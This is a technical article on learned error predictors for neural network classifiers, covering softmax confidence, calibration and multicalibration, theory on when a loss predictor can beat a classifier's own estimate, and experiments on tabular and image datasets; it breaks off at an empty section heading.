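# Learned Error Predictors for Neural Network Classifiers: Training, Self-Calibration and Limits

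## What an error predictor is and what it has to detect

A learned error predictor is a model that estimates how badly a classifier will do on a given input, without being given the correct answer. A hospital that runs a classifier on tissue images could use the estimate to decide which images to send to a pathologist and which to leave to the classifier. The error predictor may be a separate neural network or a few extra layers on the classifier. Below, the *primary classifier* is the network whose answers a user accepts or refuses. A *failure detector* is an error predictor, or any other score, together with a threshold above which the user refuses the answer.

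### The loss, and why it is missing in use

A classifier assigns an input $x$, such as a photograph, to one of $K$ classes. A neural network first computes one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network that distinguishes apes from bears gives a photograph a logit of 3 for ape and 0 for bear. The softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 95.3% for ape and 4.7% for bear, so the answer is "ape".

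A loss measures how bad a prediction was, given the correct label $y$. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is small when the network gave the correct class a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.05 if the animal is an ape and 3.05 if it is a bear. The cruder 0–1 loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over many inputs is the error rate.

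Both losses require the label $y$. The training data include labels, but in use there is none, which is usually why the classifier is being run. The network's output for the photograph is the same whichever animal it shows, but the true loss differs by a factor of about sixty.

An error predictor estimates a classifier's loss on an input whose true label is unknown. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes features of the input and of the classifier's prediction and returns an estimate of the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, p(x)) \mid x]$. The definition uses an expectation because one input can be compatible with several labels, as when a badly blurred photograph could show either of two animals. Even an ideal predictor therefore returns the average loss over the possible labels, and the true loss in a single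 case can be well above or below it. On labelled data, the mean squared difference between predicted and true loss measures how good the predictor is.

Error predictors differ in their inputs. Some use only the classifier's output probabilities, and others also use the image being classified. A third group uses values from the classifier's hidden layers, which the classifier computes before producing its output. These predictors can be small because the classifier has already done most of the image processing.

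### The classifier's own confidence, and confident errors

The simplest alternative to an error predictor is the classifier's own highest softmax probability, or softmax confidence, which requires no second model. The user rejects an answer when its softmax confidence is low. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that correct answers tend to have higher softmax confidence than wrong ones in image, text and speech tasks, and proposed it as the baseline for later work. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with more elaborate scores, including a learned confidence network, and none of them beat it across a realistic range of conditions.

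The weakness of the maximum softmax probability is the confident error, a wrong answer with a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that an image classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average softmax confidence of 80%. For a classifier of handwritten digits the figure was 86%, and the same classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler reason. The score is by definition the largest of the $K$ probabilities, so it tends to be high whether or not it belongs to the right class.

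If a classifier gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, any threshold strict enough to refuse it also refuses every correct answer below 99%. An error predictor is worth using only if it catches some of these confident errors. To do that, it has to use information in the input or the hidden layers that distinguishes them from correct answers with the same confidence.

### Three kinds of failure

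Wrong answers have different causes, and a detector that catches errors from one cause may miss errors from another. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish three causes and illustrate them with a hypothetical classifier of apes and bears.

A classifier can make *ordinary mistakes on familiar data*, meaning inputs from the same source as its training data. The image may lack the evidence needed to tell the classes apart, in which case even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong. The network may also fit that part of the data poorly.

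*Mistakes on shifted data* occur when the input differs systematically from the training data but the correct label is still one of the $K$ classes. The image may be noisy, come from another scanner, or show a breed of ape that the training set did not include. Errors are much more common on such inputs. In the experiments of Jaeger and colleagues, a network that detects tumours in tissue images was right 94.0% of the time on images like those in training and 73.9% on images from elsewhere. On a set of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 63.6% when the test images showed subtypes left out of training.

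An input may belong to a class the network was never trained on. If the ape-and-bear classifier is given a picture of a meerkat or a house number, its two probabilities must still sum to one, so it answers "ape" or "bear", and both are wrong. The cross-entropy loss is undefined because the network computes no probability for the correct class, and the 0–1 loss is always 1. An error predictor trained only on labelled apes and bears has seen no examples of this kind of failure.

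Detecting a shift is a different task from detecting a failure. The tumour classifier was still right on almost three quarters of the unfamiliar images, and a detector that refused all of them would discard those correct answers. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs unlike the training data, because its tests score methods on flagging unusual inputs, regardless of whether the classifier got them right.

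### Ranking and scale: an example with ten inputs

A score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank failures above successes, and it can be calibrated, meaning that its values match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be right, and about 10% of inputs with a predicted error chance of 10% should be misclassified.

Consider an error predictor that estimates the chance of a wrong answer on ten inputs. The numbers are invented.

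| Input | Predicted chance of error | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | right |
| 2 | 2% | right |
| 3 | 3% | right |
| 4 | 4% | right |
| 5 | 5% | right |
| 6 | 6% | right |
| 7 | 7% | right |
| 8 | 9% | wrong |
| 9 | 11% | wrong |
| 10 | 12% | wrong |

The ranking is perfect. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs, and the failure scores higher in every pair, so the AUROC is 100%. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

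The predictions are badly scaled, averaging 6% when the classifier is wrong on 30% of the inputs. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and observed error rates across groups of inputs with similar scores, weighted by group size. For inputs 1 to 7, the mean prediction is 4% and the observed error rate is 0%. For inputs 8 to 10, they are 10.7% and 100%. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 89.3, or 29.6 percentage points.

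A threshold turns the score into a detector. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the user accepts the classifier's answer, and selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers.

| Refuse if the score is above | Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 8% | 7 | 70% | 0% |
| 10% | 8 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 11% | 9 | 90% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 100% | 30% |

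No other score could do better at these levels of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the limit for a classifier with overall accuracy $a$. The accepted answers can all be right up to a coverage of $a$, and beyond that their accuracy is at most $a$ divided by the coverage. Here $a$ is 0.7, so the limit at 80% coverage is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, which matches the 12.5% risk in the table. The last row shows how predictions on the wrong scale can cause harm. A user who trusted the predictions and refused only inputs predicted to be more likely wrong than right would accept everything, including the three errors.

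Multiplying every score by five corrects the scale in this case, raising the average prediction to 30%, which equals the observed error rate. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 100% and the selective risk at each level of coverage stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same inputs accepted at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all logits by one constant, is a partial exception because it can reorder some inputs when there are three or more classes, though the effect is small.

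A predictor can also be calibrated but useless as a detector. One that returned 30% for every input would be calibrated on these ten inputs, but its AUROC would be 50%, and any threshold would accept all the answers or none.

Whether a detector's scores must match the actual probability of error depends on how they are used. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ranking is enough for any accept-or-refuse decision, since the user can choose the cut-off on labelled validation data, for instance the one that leaves at most 5% errors. This is reasonable when the labelled data resemble the inputs met in use, because the chosen cut-off then works even if the scores are systematically too high or too low. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, says that calibration is often necessary for a good threshold. This is reasonable when the threshold is a probability derived from how harmful errors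 are compared with refusals ("refuse if the chance of error exceeds 10%"). Calibration is also needed when a person reads the score directly as a probability.

Real classifiers can also produce confidence scores that rank inputs well but are too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC for separating noise from correctly classified digits was 90%. On CIFAR-10, mistakes averaged 80% confidence, but the AUROC for separating them from correct answers was 93%.

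A confident error damages the ranking. Suppose the predicted chance of error for input 8, a failure, were 0.5% instead of 9%. It would then score below all seven successes, so only 14 of the 21 pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would drop to 67%. At 70% coverage, the selective risk would rise from zero to one in seven. Every threshold that accepted any answer would also accept this wrong one, and no order-preserving recalibration could change that.

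### Early history

Learned failure predictors appeared in computer vision in the 2010s. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, observed that vision systems often failed without warning, and presented ALERT, a general method for predicting the likely accuracy of several kinds of system. In the same year Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, grouped misclassified images by describable attributes to produce "specification sheets" of the conditions under which a recogniser of faces or animal species fails. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, put a failure predictor on a drone that flew through forest with a single forward camera. The predictor took raw images and the motion between frames as input, and learned from 50,000 images how well the vision system could tell clear flight paths from blocked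 ones. When the predictor's score passed 0.5, the drone made an evasive movement to get a better view. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing, and the learned score identified bad depth estimates better than the vision system's own measure of uncertainty did. *IVOA* (2019), a paper on obstacle avoidance, also described a separately trained model as more rigorous than relying on the vision system's own uncertainty.

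Two 2019 papers extended the idea to predictors that read a deep classifier's hidden layers. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small loss prediction module to a network to choose which unlabelled images were worth paying people to label. Corbière and colleagues built a confidence network specifically to detect failures by estimating the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In 2025, Gollakota and colleagues wrote that loss prediction had still received little theoretical analysis, despite plenty of applied work.

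## Checking whether a separate predictor can beat the classifier's own estimate

Before training an error predictor, a user can check whether it could beat the classifier's own estimate of its loss. The classifier's probabilities already imply this estimate, so computing it takes no labels or further training. A separate predictor is worth training only if its estimates come closer to the true losses. Gollakota and colleagues proved that this can happen only where the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong, and that the same predictor can then be used to correct them.

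### The self-entropy estimate

The theory covers classifiers with two classes, though many of the results extend to more. Such a classifier gives each input a probability $p$ that the label $y$ is 1 rather than 0. If labels really did occur with that probability, the average loss on such inputs would be

$$H(p) = p\,\ell(1,p) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,p)$$

The self-entropy estimate is the classifier's expected loss if its predicted probabilities are correct. For the squared loss, $(y-p)^2$, it equals $p(1-p)$. For the cross-entropy loss, it is the Shannon entropy of the predicted probabilities, hence the name. For the 0–1 loss, it is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, or, with $K$ classes, one minus the highest softmax probability. Refusing inputs with low softmax confidence is therefore the same as refusing those with a high self-entropy estimate of the 0–1 loss.

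The main results assume a proper loss, one whose average is lowest when $p$ equals the true probability. Squared loss and cross-entropy are both proper. The proofs also assume that the loss stays between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy does so only if $p$ is kept a minimum distance from 0 and 1 and the loss is rescaled.

### Advantage and access

Let $g$ be a loss predictor and $\ell$ the true loss on a labelled input. Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage of $g$ as the amount by which it lowers the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate:

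$$\text{adv}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - H(p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - g)^2\big]$$

Noise from inputs that can occur with either label is the same in both terms, so it cancels. A negative advantage means the trained predictor is worse than the classifier's own estimate.

The advantage a predictor can reach depends on the information it receives. Gollakota and colleagues call a predictor *prediction-only* if it receives only $p$, *input-aware* if it also receives the input features, and *representation-aware* if it receives both of these and some processed version of the input. Values from the classifier's hidden layers contain only information already in the input, whereas representations from another model or from human experts can contain new information.

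### Multicalibration

A predictor can be well calibrated over a whole population and still have large errors in part of it. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical predictor whose probabilities match observed frequencies among patients in general, but not among the few with a certain medical history. These patients are too few to change the overall calibration error much, but a doctor would have no reason to trust the predictor's output for them.

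Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to rule out such cases. It requires calibration within every subgroup that a chosen class $\mathcal{C}$ of test functions can pick out. The multicalibration error is the largest gap that any of these functions finds:

$$\text{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big|\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,c]\big|$$

Each test function $c$ assigns every input a weight between −1 and 1. If the weight is 1 inside a subgroup and 0 outside it, the expectation is the subgroup's share of the population times the gap between its observed rate and its average prediction. A function that reveals a large gap is a *witness* to a multicalibration violation. The test functions have the same levels of access as the loss predictors. Functions that use only $p$ test for ordinary calibration, and functions that also use the input or a representation of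 it test for stricter forms.

### Why an advantage exposes a fault in the classifier

Every proper loss has the form

$$\ell(y,p) = H(p) + (y-p)\,H'(p)$$

where $H'(p)$ is the slope of $H$ and equals $\ell(1,p) - \ell(0,p)$, the difference between the losses under the two labels. For the squared loss the slope is $1-2p$. Moving $H(p)$ to the left gives the error of the self-entropy estimate:

$$\ell - H(p) = (y-p)\,H'(p)$$

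Now write $\delta = g - H(p)$ for the correction that the loss predictor makes to the self-entropy estimate. Substituting both expressions into the definition of advantage and expanding the squares gives

$$\text{adv}(g) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\big] - \mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$$

The last term can only reduce the advantage. A predictor with advantage $a$ must therefore satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)\big] \ge \frac{a}{2}$$

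This is a multicalibration violation of at least $a/2$. The witness is $\delta H'(p)$, which anyone with the loss predictor and the classifier can compute. If the classifier's probabilities were right for every combination of features the predictor uses, the expectation would be zero and no correction could help.

The argument also runs backwards. Suppose some $\delta$ between −1 and 1 gives a violation of size $b$. Then the predictor $H(p) + b\delta$ has an advantage of at least $2b^2 - b^2 = b^2$. Theorem 4.1 of Gollakota and colleagues, which is Theorem 7 in the published version, combines the two directions:

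$$\frac{1}{2}\max_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \text{adv}(g) \;\le\; \text{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p) \;\le\; \sqrt{\max_{g \in \mathcal{F}'} \text{adv}(g)}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of loss predictors, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the witness $(g-H(p))H'(p)$ for each $g \in \mathcal{F}$, and $\mathcal{F}'$ adds to $\mathcal{F}$ mixtures of its members and the self-entropy estimate. So finding a useful loss predictor is about as hard as auditing the classifier for multicalibration.

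A witness can also be used to correct the classifier, because adding a suitable multiple of it to $p$ brings the probabilities closer to the labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a form of this result in which, if the multicalibration error is $b$, some correction lowers the classifier's squared error by at least $b^2$.

### A worked example with two scanners

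Suppose a classifier gives each image in a group of tissue images a 0.9 probability of showing a tumour. Half the images come from scanner A, and 90% of those show a tumour. The other half come from scanner B, and only 50% of those do. Under squared loss, the loss is 0.01 for an image that shows a tumour and 0.81 for one that doesn't.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tumour rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
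| Self-entropy estimate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Expected loss | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate | 0.0576 | 0.2624 | 0.1600 |
| Mean squared error of an ideal loss predictor | 0.0576 | 0.1600 | 0.1088 |

The self-entropy estimate is right for scanner A but far too low for scanner B. An ideal loss predictor returns 0.09 for A and 0.41 for B. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.1600 to 0.1088, an advantage of 0.0512. The same figure comes from squaring the 0.32 correction for scanner B and halving the result, because only half the images need correcting.

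The theorem guarantees a violation of at least 0.0256. For scanner B, the correction is 0.32, the slope $H'(0.9)$ is −0.8, and the true rate minus $p$ is −0.4. Their product is 0.1024, and averaging over both scanners gives a violation of 0.0512, twice the guaranteed minimum. The witness is 0.32 × (−0.8) = −0.256 for scanner B and zero for scanner A. The negative value means that the classifier's probabilities for scanner B are too high. Adding about 1.56 times the witness to $p$ lowers squared error the most. This moves $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 for scanner B and leaves it unchanged for scanner A.

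After this correction, the self-entropy estimate for scanner B is 0.25. The true loss is also 0.25 whichever label an image has, so the advantage is zero. The correction improves the classifier too, lowering its average squared loss from 0.25 to 0.17.

A prediction-only predictor cannot separate the scanners, because every image in the group has the same $p$. At best, it can return the average loss of 0.25 for all of them, which gives an advantage of 0.0256, half of what an input-aware predictor could achieve. Ordinary recalibration cannot separate the scanners either. It would replace 0.9 with the group's average rate of 0.7, which is calibrated for the group but too low for scanner A and too high for scanner B. The self-entropy estimate would then be 0.21 for every image, while the expected losses would be 0.13 for scanner A and 0.29 for scanner B, so an input-aware predictor would still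 have an advantage of 0.0064.

Measuring even a real advantage of this kind takes a reasonable number of labelled examples. The standard error of the 0.0512 in the example would be about 0.019 with 100 images and about 0.006 with 1,000.

### Blind spots

The violation that a loss predictor exposes includes the factor $H'(p)$, so the check misses violations where $H'(p) = 0$. For the squared loss, this happens at $p = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.25 under either label and the self-entropy estimate is therefore always right. A classifier that returned 0.5 for every image would pass the check even if 99% of the images showed tumours.

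The check is weak near the blind spot. Suppose the true rate on some group is 0.4 below the classifier's probability. At $p = 0.9$, an ideal loss predictor would have an advantage of 0.1024. At $p = 0.55$, where the slope is only −0.1, the advantage would be 0.0016, which is 64 times smaller.

A positive advantage is evidence of a fault in the classifier, but an advantage of zero does not show that it has none. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the check with several losses that miss faults at different probabilities. Missing faults near 0.5 does less harm when the goal is to refuse unreliable predictions, because in a two-class problem those inputs already have the lowest confidence and a cautious user would refuse them anyway. Confident errors occur far from 0.5, where $H'(p)$ is large and the check is most sensitive.

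### Experiments on customer records and images

Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two public tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six families of classifier: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks. For each classifier, they trained four kinds of input-aware loss predictor to estimate its squared loss: a decision tree, boosted trees (XGBoost), support vector regression and a perceptron with three hidden layers. To measure multicalibration, they divided Credit Default into 13 subgroups and Bank Marketing into 15, using features such as occupation, education and gender, and took the largest calibration error in any subgroup.

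The loss predictor's advantage rose with the worst subgroup's calibration error, for every kind of loss predictor tested. Naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees were poorly calibrated, and the loss predictor did best on the subgroups where their calibration was worst. Logistic regression, random forests and perceptrons were well calibrated, and their loss predictors had negligible advantage even within single subgroups. The six families differ in more than calibration, so the correlation alone doesn't show that calibration explains the advantage, but it does match the theorem's prediction.

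These are small models on tables of customer data. Rabanser and Papernot ran a similar check on a ResNet-18, a common image network. They trained it on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to fit a small predictor of its 0–1 loss from the 512 values of the last hidden layer. They repeated this after every pass through the training data and recorded how the advantage had changed since the first pass.

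On CIFAR-10, the loss predictor's advantage stayed nearly constant during training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its advantage over the plain softmax grew considerably, and temperature scaling didn't prevent this. The advantage grew even more on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models. The loss predictor gained little over an ensemble of five networks on any of the three datasets. The result of the check therefore depends on the data, even for the same network design, so a user has to run it on their own task. Rabanser and Papernot plotted changes in the advantage and not its absolute value, so a flat line does not prove that the loss predictor had no advantage.

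Advantages are often small, but even a small one can leave room for a much better detector. Let $a$ be the largest advantage that any predictor could reach for the 0–1 loss. Accepting inputs in the ideal order instead of in order of softmax confidence can raise the accuracy of the accepted answers, at coverage $c$, by at most $\sqrt{2a/c}$. Rabanser and Papernot give the bound as $\sqrt{2a}$, but their proof omits a division by $c$, which matters when coverage is low. With an advantage of 0.005 and half the inputs accepted, the limit is 14 percentage points. The bound doesn't show that a trained predictor will achieve that gain.

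### Two-headed networks and extra information

Gollakota and colleagues consider networks with a second head that predicts the loss, such as Yoo and Kweon's. They conclude that when training ends, either the loss head has little advantage over the self-entropy estimate, or the classification head could be improved using values the network already computes. They would prefer the loss head of a well-trained network to be redundant.

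The loss head can still be useful while the two heads train together, since it may reveal regions where the classifier is miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues compare it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminator helps the generator improve, but by the end of training it should no longer be able to distinguish generated images from real ones. A loss head also makes sense when the main task does not produce class probabilities. For example, the image segmentation system Segment Anything has a module that predicts how well its outlines overlap the correct ones, and there may be no self-entropy estimate to use instead.

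The conclusion is also weaker for a user who cannot change the classifier. A hospital that buys a model may have labelled images but no means of retraining the network. An error predictor that beats the classifier's own estimate is useful to the hospital, even though the supplier could in principle have used the same information to improve the model. With more than two classes, that information may not be enough to correct the answer. A high predicted loss on an image that the classifier labels "cat" means that the probability of "cat" should fall, but does not show which other class's probability should rise.

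An error predictor is most likely to beat the classifier's own estimate when it has information the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network that screens X-rays and was trained on data from several hospitals. A hospital using it may also have doctors' observations and the patient's history. The network can be multicalibrated with respect to everything visible in the X-ray and still be wrong for patients with a certain history, and a very simple predictor that uses the history could detect this. A large pretrained model can also provide features that the original classifier lacked.

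### Regressing the loss or computing it from probabilities

If the check does show room for improvement, there are two ways to build the estimate. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, compared them. One is regression: record the classifier's loss on labelled inputs and train a model to predict it. The other, which they call calibration-based, estimates the probability of each class and computes the expected loss from those probabilities. Let $\ell_k(x)$ be the classifier's loss if the correct class is $k$, which anyone can compute from its output, and let $q_k(x)$ be the estimated probability of class $k$. The predicted loss is

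$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k(x)\,q_k(x)$$

If the $q_k$ are the classifier's own probabilities, the predicted loss is the self-entropy estimate. The $q_k$ can also come from another network, which then acts as a judge. In the previous section, the classifier gave the photograph a 95.3% probability of ape, and the possible losses were 0.05 and 3.05, so the self-entropy estimate is 0.19. If a second network gives ape a probability of only 60%, the predicted loss rises to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.05 = 1.25.

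#### The theoretical case

Proposition 1 is a standard learning bound for regression. It concerns the mean absolute distance $R$ between the predicted and the expected loss. With $n$ labelled examples, losses below $M$ and probability at least $1-\eta$, the trained regressor $\hat\theta$ and the best regressor in its class, $\theta^*$, satisfy

$$R(\hat\theta) - R(\theta^*) \le 2\hat{\mathcal{R}}_n(\mathcal{G}) + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

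The Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_n(\mathcal{G})$ measures how well the class of regressors $\mathcal{G}$ can fit random noise. Flexible models have a higher complexity and need more data. The bound limits only the distance to the best regressor in the class, which may be poor. Its proof also equates distance from single observed losses with distance from the expected loss. These distances differ for absolute error, which affects the experiments below.

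Proposition 2 justifies the calibration-based method under weak realizability, the assumption that the judge can represent the true class probabilities. Minimising cross-entropy or squared error then recovers those probabilities, and putting them into the formula gives the exact expected loss.

Theorem 1 gives a bound like that of Proposition 1 for the calibration-based estimate and adds one that depends on the quality of the probabilities. No class can contribute more than $M$ times the error in its probability, so

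$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat r - r| \;\le\; M\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k}|q_k - p^*_k|$$

where $r$ is the expected loss and $p^*_k$ the true probability of class $k$. For a trained judge under weak realizability, the right-hand side is in turn at most

$$M\sqrt{K\left(2\hat{\mathcal{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}\right)}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the judge's class of functions. Better probabilities therefore guarantee better loss estimates, but the factor $M$ can be large. For cross-entropy it is 13.8 even if no predicted probability falls below one in a million.

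Proposition 3 describes a case in which the calibration-based method must beat regression. It assumes that every input has one certain label, the judge can represent the true probabilities, and the loss is 0–1. The error of the calibration-based estimate then shrinks towards zero as data accumulate and the complexity term falls. For some classifiers, however, regression leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The proof uses a classifier that changes its answer on a fat Cantor set, a set of points with positive total length that contains no interval. The resulting pattern of right and wrong answers is too jagged for any continuous regressor to match.

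The comparison is slightly uneven because it assumes that the judge can learn the truth but does not assume the same of the regressor. If the data were perfectly separable, a judge that knew the true probabilities would also never misclassify anything, so a user could replace the classifier with it.

#### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Vasilyev and colleagues used three image networks of increasing strength: a small convolutional network (CNN), a compact ResNet and an EfficientNet that had already learned from the large ImageNet collection. Their reported training accuracies were 77.7%, 85.4% and 92.4%. The researchers used half of CIFAR-10 to train the classifiers, 40% for the features and the loss regressor, and 10% for testing. These are the errors in estimating the cross-entropy loss of the CNN, whose average loss was 1.30:

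| Source of the estimate | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CNN's probabilities | 0.96 | 4.06 |
| EfficientNet's probabilities | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet's probabilities, rescaled | 1.71 | 5.13 |
| Regression with a CNN | 2.36 | 10.86 |
| Regression on a trained classifier's features | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| Regression with an EfficientNet | 2.77 | 15.10 |

The absolute errors should be interpreted with care because they compare each estimate with a single observed loss rather than the expected loss. Always predicting zero would give a mean absolute error of 1.30, the average loss, which is lower than the error of two of the three regressors. Predicting zero can even give a lower error than predicting the exact expected loss. For example, if the loss on some kind of image is 0.05 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, the expected loss is 0.545. Predicting 0.545 gives a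 mean absolute error of 0.89, whereas predicting zero gives 0.545. Mean squared error doesn't have this problem, because the expected loss minimises it.

On squared error, the CNN's probabilities and the best regressor are practically tied, at 4.06 and 4.07. In Gollakota and colleagues' terms, the regressor's advantage over the self-entropy estimate is −0.01, while EfficientNet's is 3.09. Most of the gain comes from having a stronger network judge a weaker one. The results for the ResNet classifier also support this conclusion, since EfficientNet's probabilities had a squared error of 1.40, compared with 1.92 for those of a smaller network. The three regressors scored between 1.83 and 1.89, so the calibration-based method beat them with EfficientNet as the judge but did slightly worse with the smaller network.

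This is another case of extra information, since EfficientNet had been trained on ImageNet and the other networks had not. It is also unclear why anyone would keep the CNN if an EfficientNet is available. One possible reason is to save compute by running the stronger network on only some of the inputs, but an error predictor has to run on every input whose classification it checks.

However, a stronger judge did not always do better. In a further experiment, Vasilyev and colleagues charged a fixed cost for every refused image and the classifier's loss for every accepted one. For the CNN classifier, the ResNet was as good a judge as EfficientNet, with absolute errors of 0.45 and 0.47 and nearly equal total costs. For the ResNet classifier, the ResNet's own probabilities had a lower absolute error than EfficientNet's (0.48 against 0.62) but led to worse decisions when the refusal cost was low.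 At a cost of 0.2 per refusal, the ResNet's probabilities gave an average cost of 0.22, more than the 0.20 from refusing every image, while EfficientNet's gave 0.13. At a cost of 2.0 per refusal, the ResNet's probabilities did better, with an average cost of 0.57 against 0.61 for EfficientNet's.

In the same experiment, a regressor that used EfficientNet's features averaged 0.28 for the CNN and 0.25 for the ResNet, worse than the 0.2 penalty for refusing every input. Access to a stronger network's features was evidently not enough. The regressor still had to learn from single, noisy losses how those features relate to another network's mistakes, whereas the calibration-based formula accounts exactly for the classifier's output.

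The poor results of the rescaled probabilities are harder to explain. Rescaling EfficientNet's probabilities raised its squared error from 0.97 to 5.13 for the CNN, and from 1.40 to 5.46 for the ResNet. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest that the method, a form of temperature scaling, calibrates probabilities across groups of inputs but distorts them for individual inputs. The loss formula magnifies such distortions. Suppose a classifier gives one class a probability of 95.5% and each of nine others 0.5%. Its loss is 0.05 if the favoured class is correct and 5.3 if any other is. If a judge gives the favoured class 99%, the estimated loss is 0.10, but flattening that 99% to 80% raises the estimate to 1.10.

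That explains how rescaling could do so much damage, but not why a properly fitted temperature would flatten the probabilities so much. A temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, is always an option, and temperature scaling consistently improved calibration in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. More likely, the fitted temperature was too high for the test images. Anyone who rescales a judge's probabilities can detect this by comparing the squared error of the predicted losses before and after rescaling, using held-out labelled data.

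## Choosing the target, the inputs and the training examples

Training an error predictor by regression requires choosing the number it estimates, the information it receives and the examples it learns from. The examples usually cause the most trouble, because a well-trained classifier makes few mistakes on its own training data.

### Possible targets

Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph probabilities of 60% for bear, 30% for ape and 10% for wolf, so it answers "bear". Let $\hat p$ be the highest probability, here 0.6, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

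| Target | Formula | Value if the animal is an ape (answer wrong) | Value if it is a bear (answer right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $-\log p_y$ | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Correctness | $c$ | 0 | 1 |
| True-class probability | $p_y$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True-class ratio | $p_y/\hat p$ | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gap | $c-\hat p$ | −0.60 | 0.40 |

A regressor that minimises squared error learns the average of its target over inputs with the same features. Of the targets in the table, only the classifier's cross-entropy loss has an average equal to the expected cross-entropy loss. However, this loss has no upper limit. If the classifier gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.01%, the loss is 9.2. A predictor that returns 1 for that image has a squared error of 67, about the same as the total for 270 images on which it is off by 0.5. A few extreme mistakes can therefore dominate training.

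Correctness has no extreme values, and its average is the probability that the answer is right, which a user needs to set a threshold. But it treats all mistakes alike. A misclassified ape counts as 0 whether the classifier gave "ape" slightly less probability than "bear" or a probability of only 0.01%.

The true-class probability equals $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so it ranks single examples from best to worst in the same order as the loss but stays between 0 and 1. It compresses the differences between bad mistakes. Probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, for example, differ by less than 0.01, although the corresponding losses are 4.6 and 9.2. Even a perfect estimate of the true-class probability would not rank inputs exactly by their chance of error, because its average also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are correct and it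 gives its answer 60%. The answer then has a 60% chance of being right, but the average true-class probability is 0.52 if a single rival class has the other 40% and 0.38 if ten rivals have 4% each.

Adding the gap to the softmax confidence gives correctness. Where the classifier is calibrated, the gap averages zero, so the predictor only has to learn where the classifier's confidence is wrong. The gap is also the error of the self-entropy estimate of the 0–1 loss, with the sign reversed. Like correctness, the gap does not depend on how much probability the classifier gave the true class when its answer was wrong.

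### The confidence network

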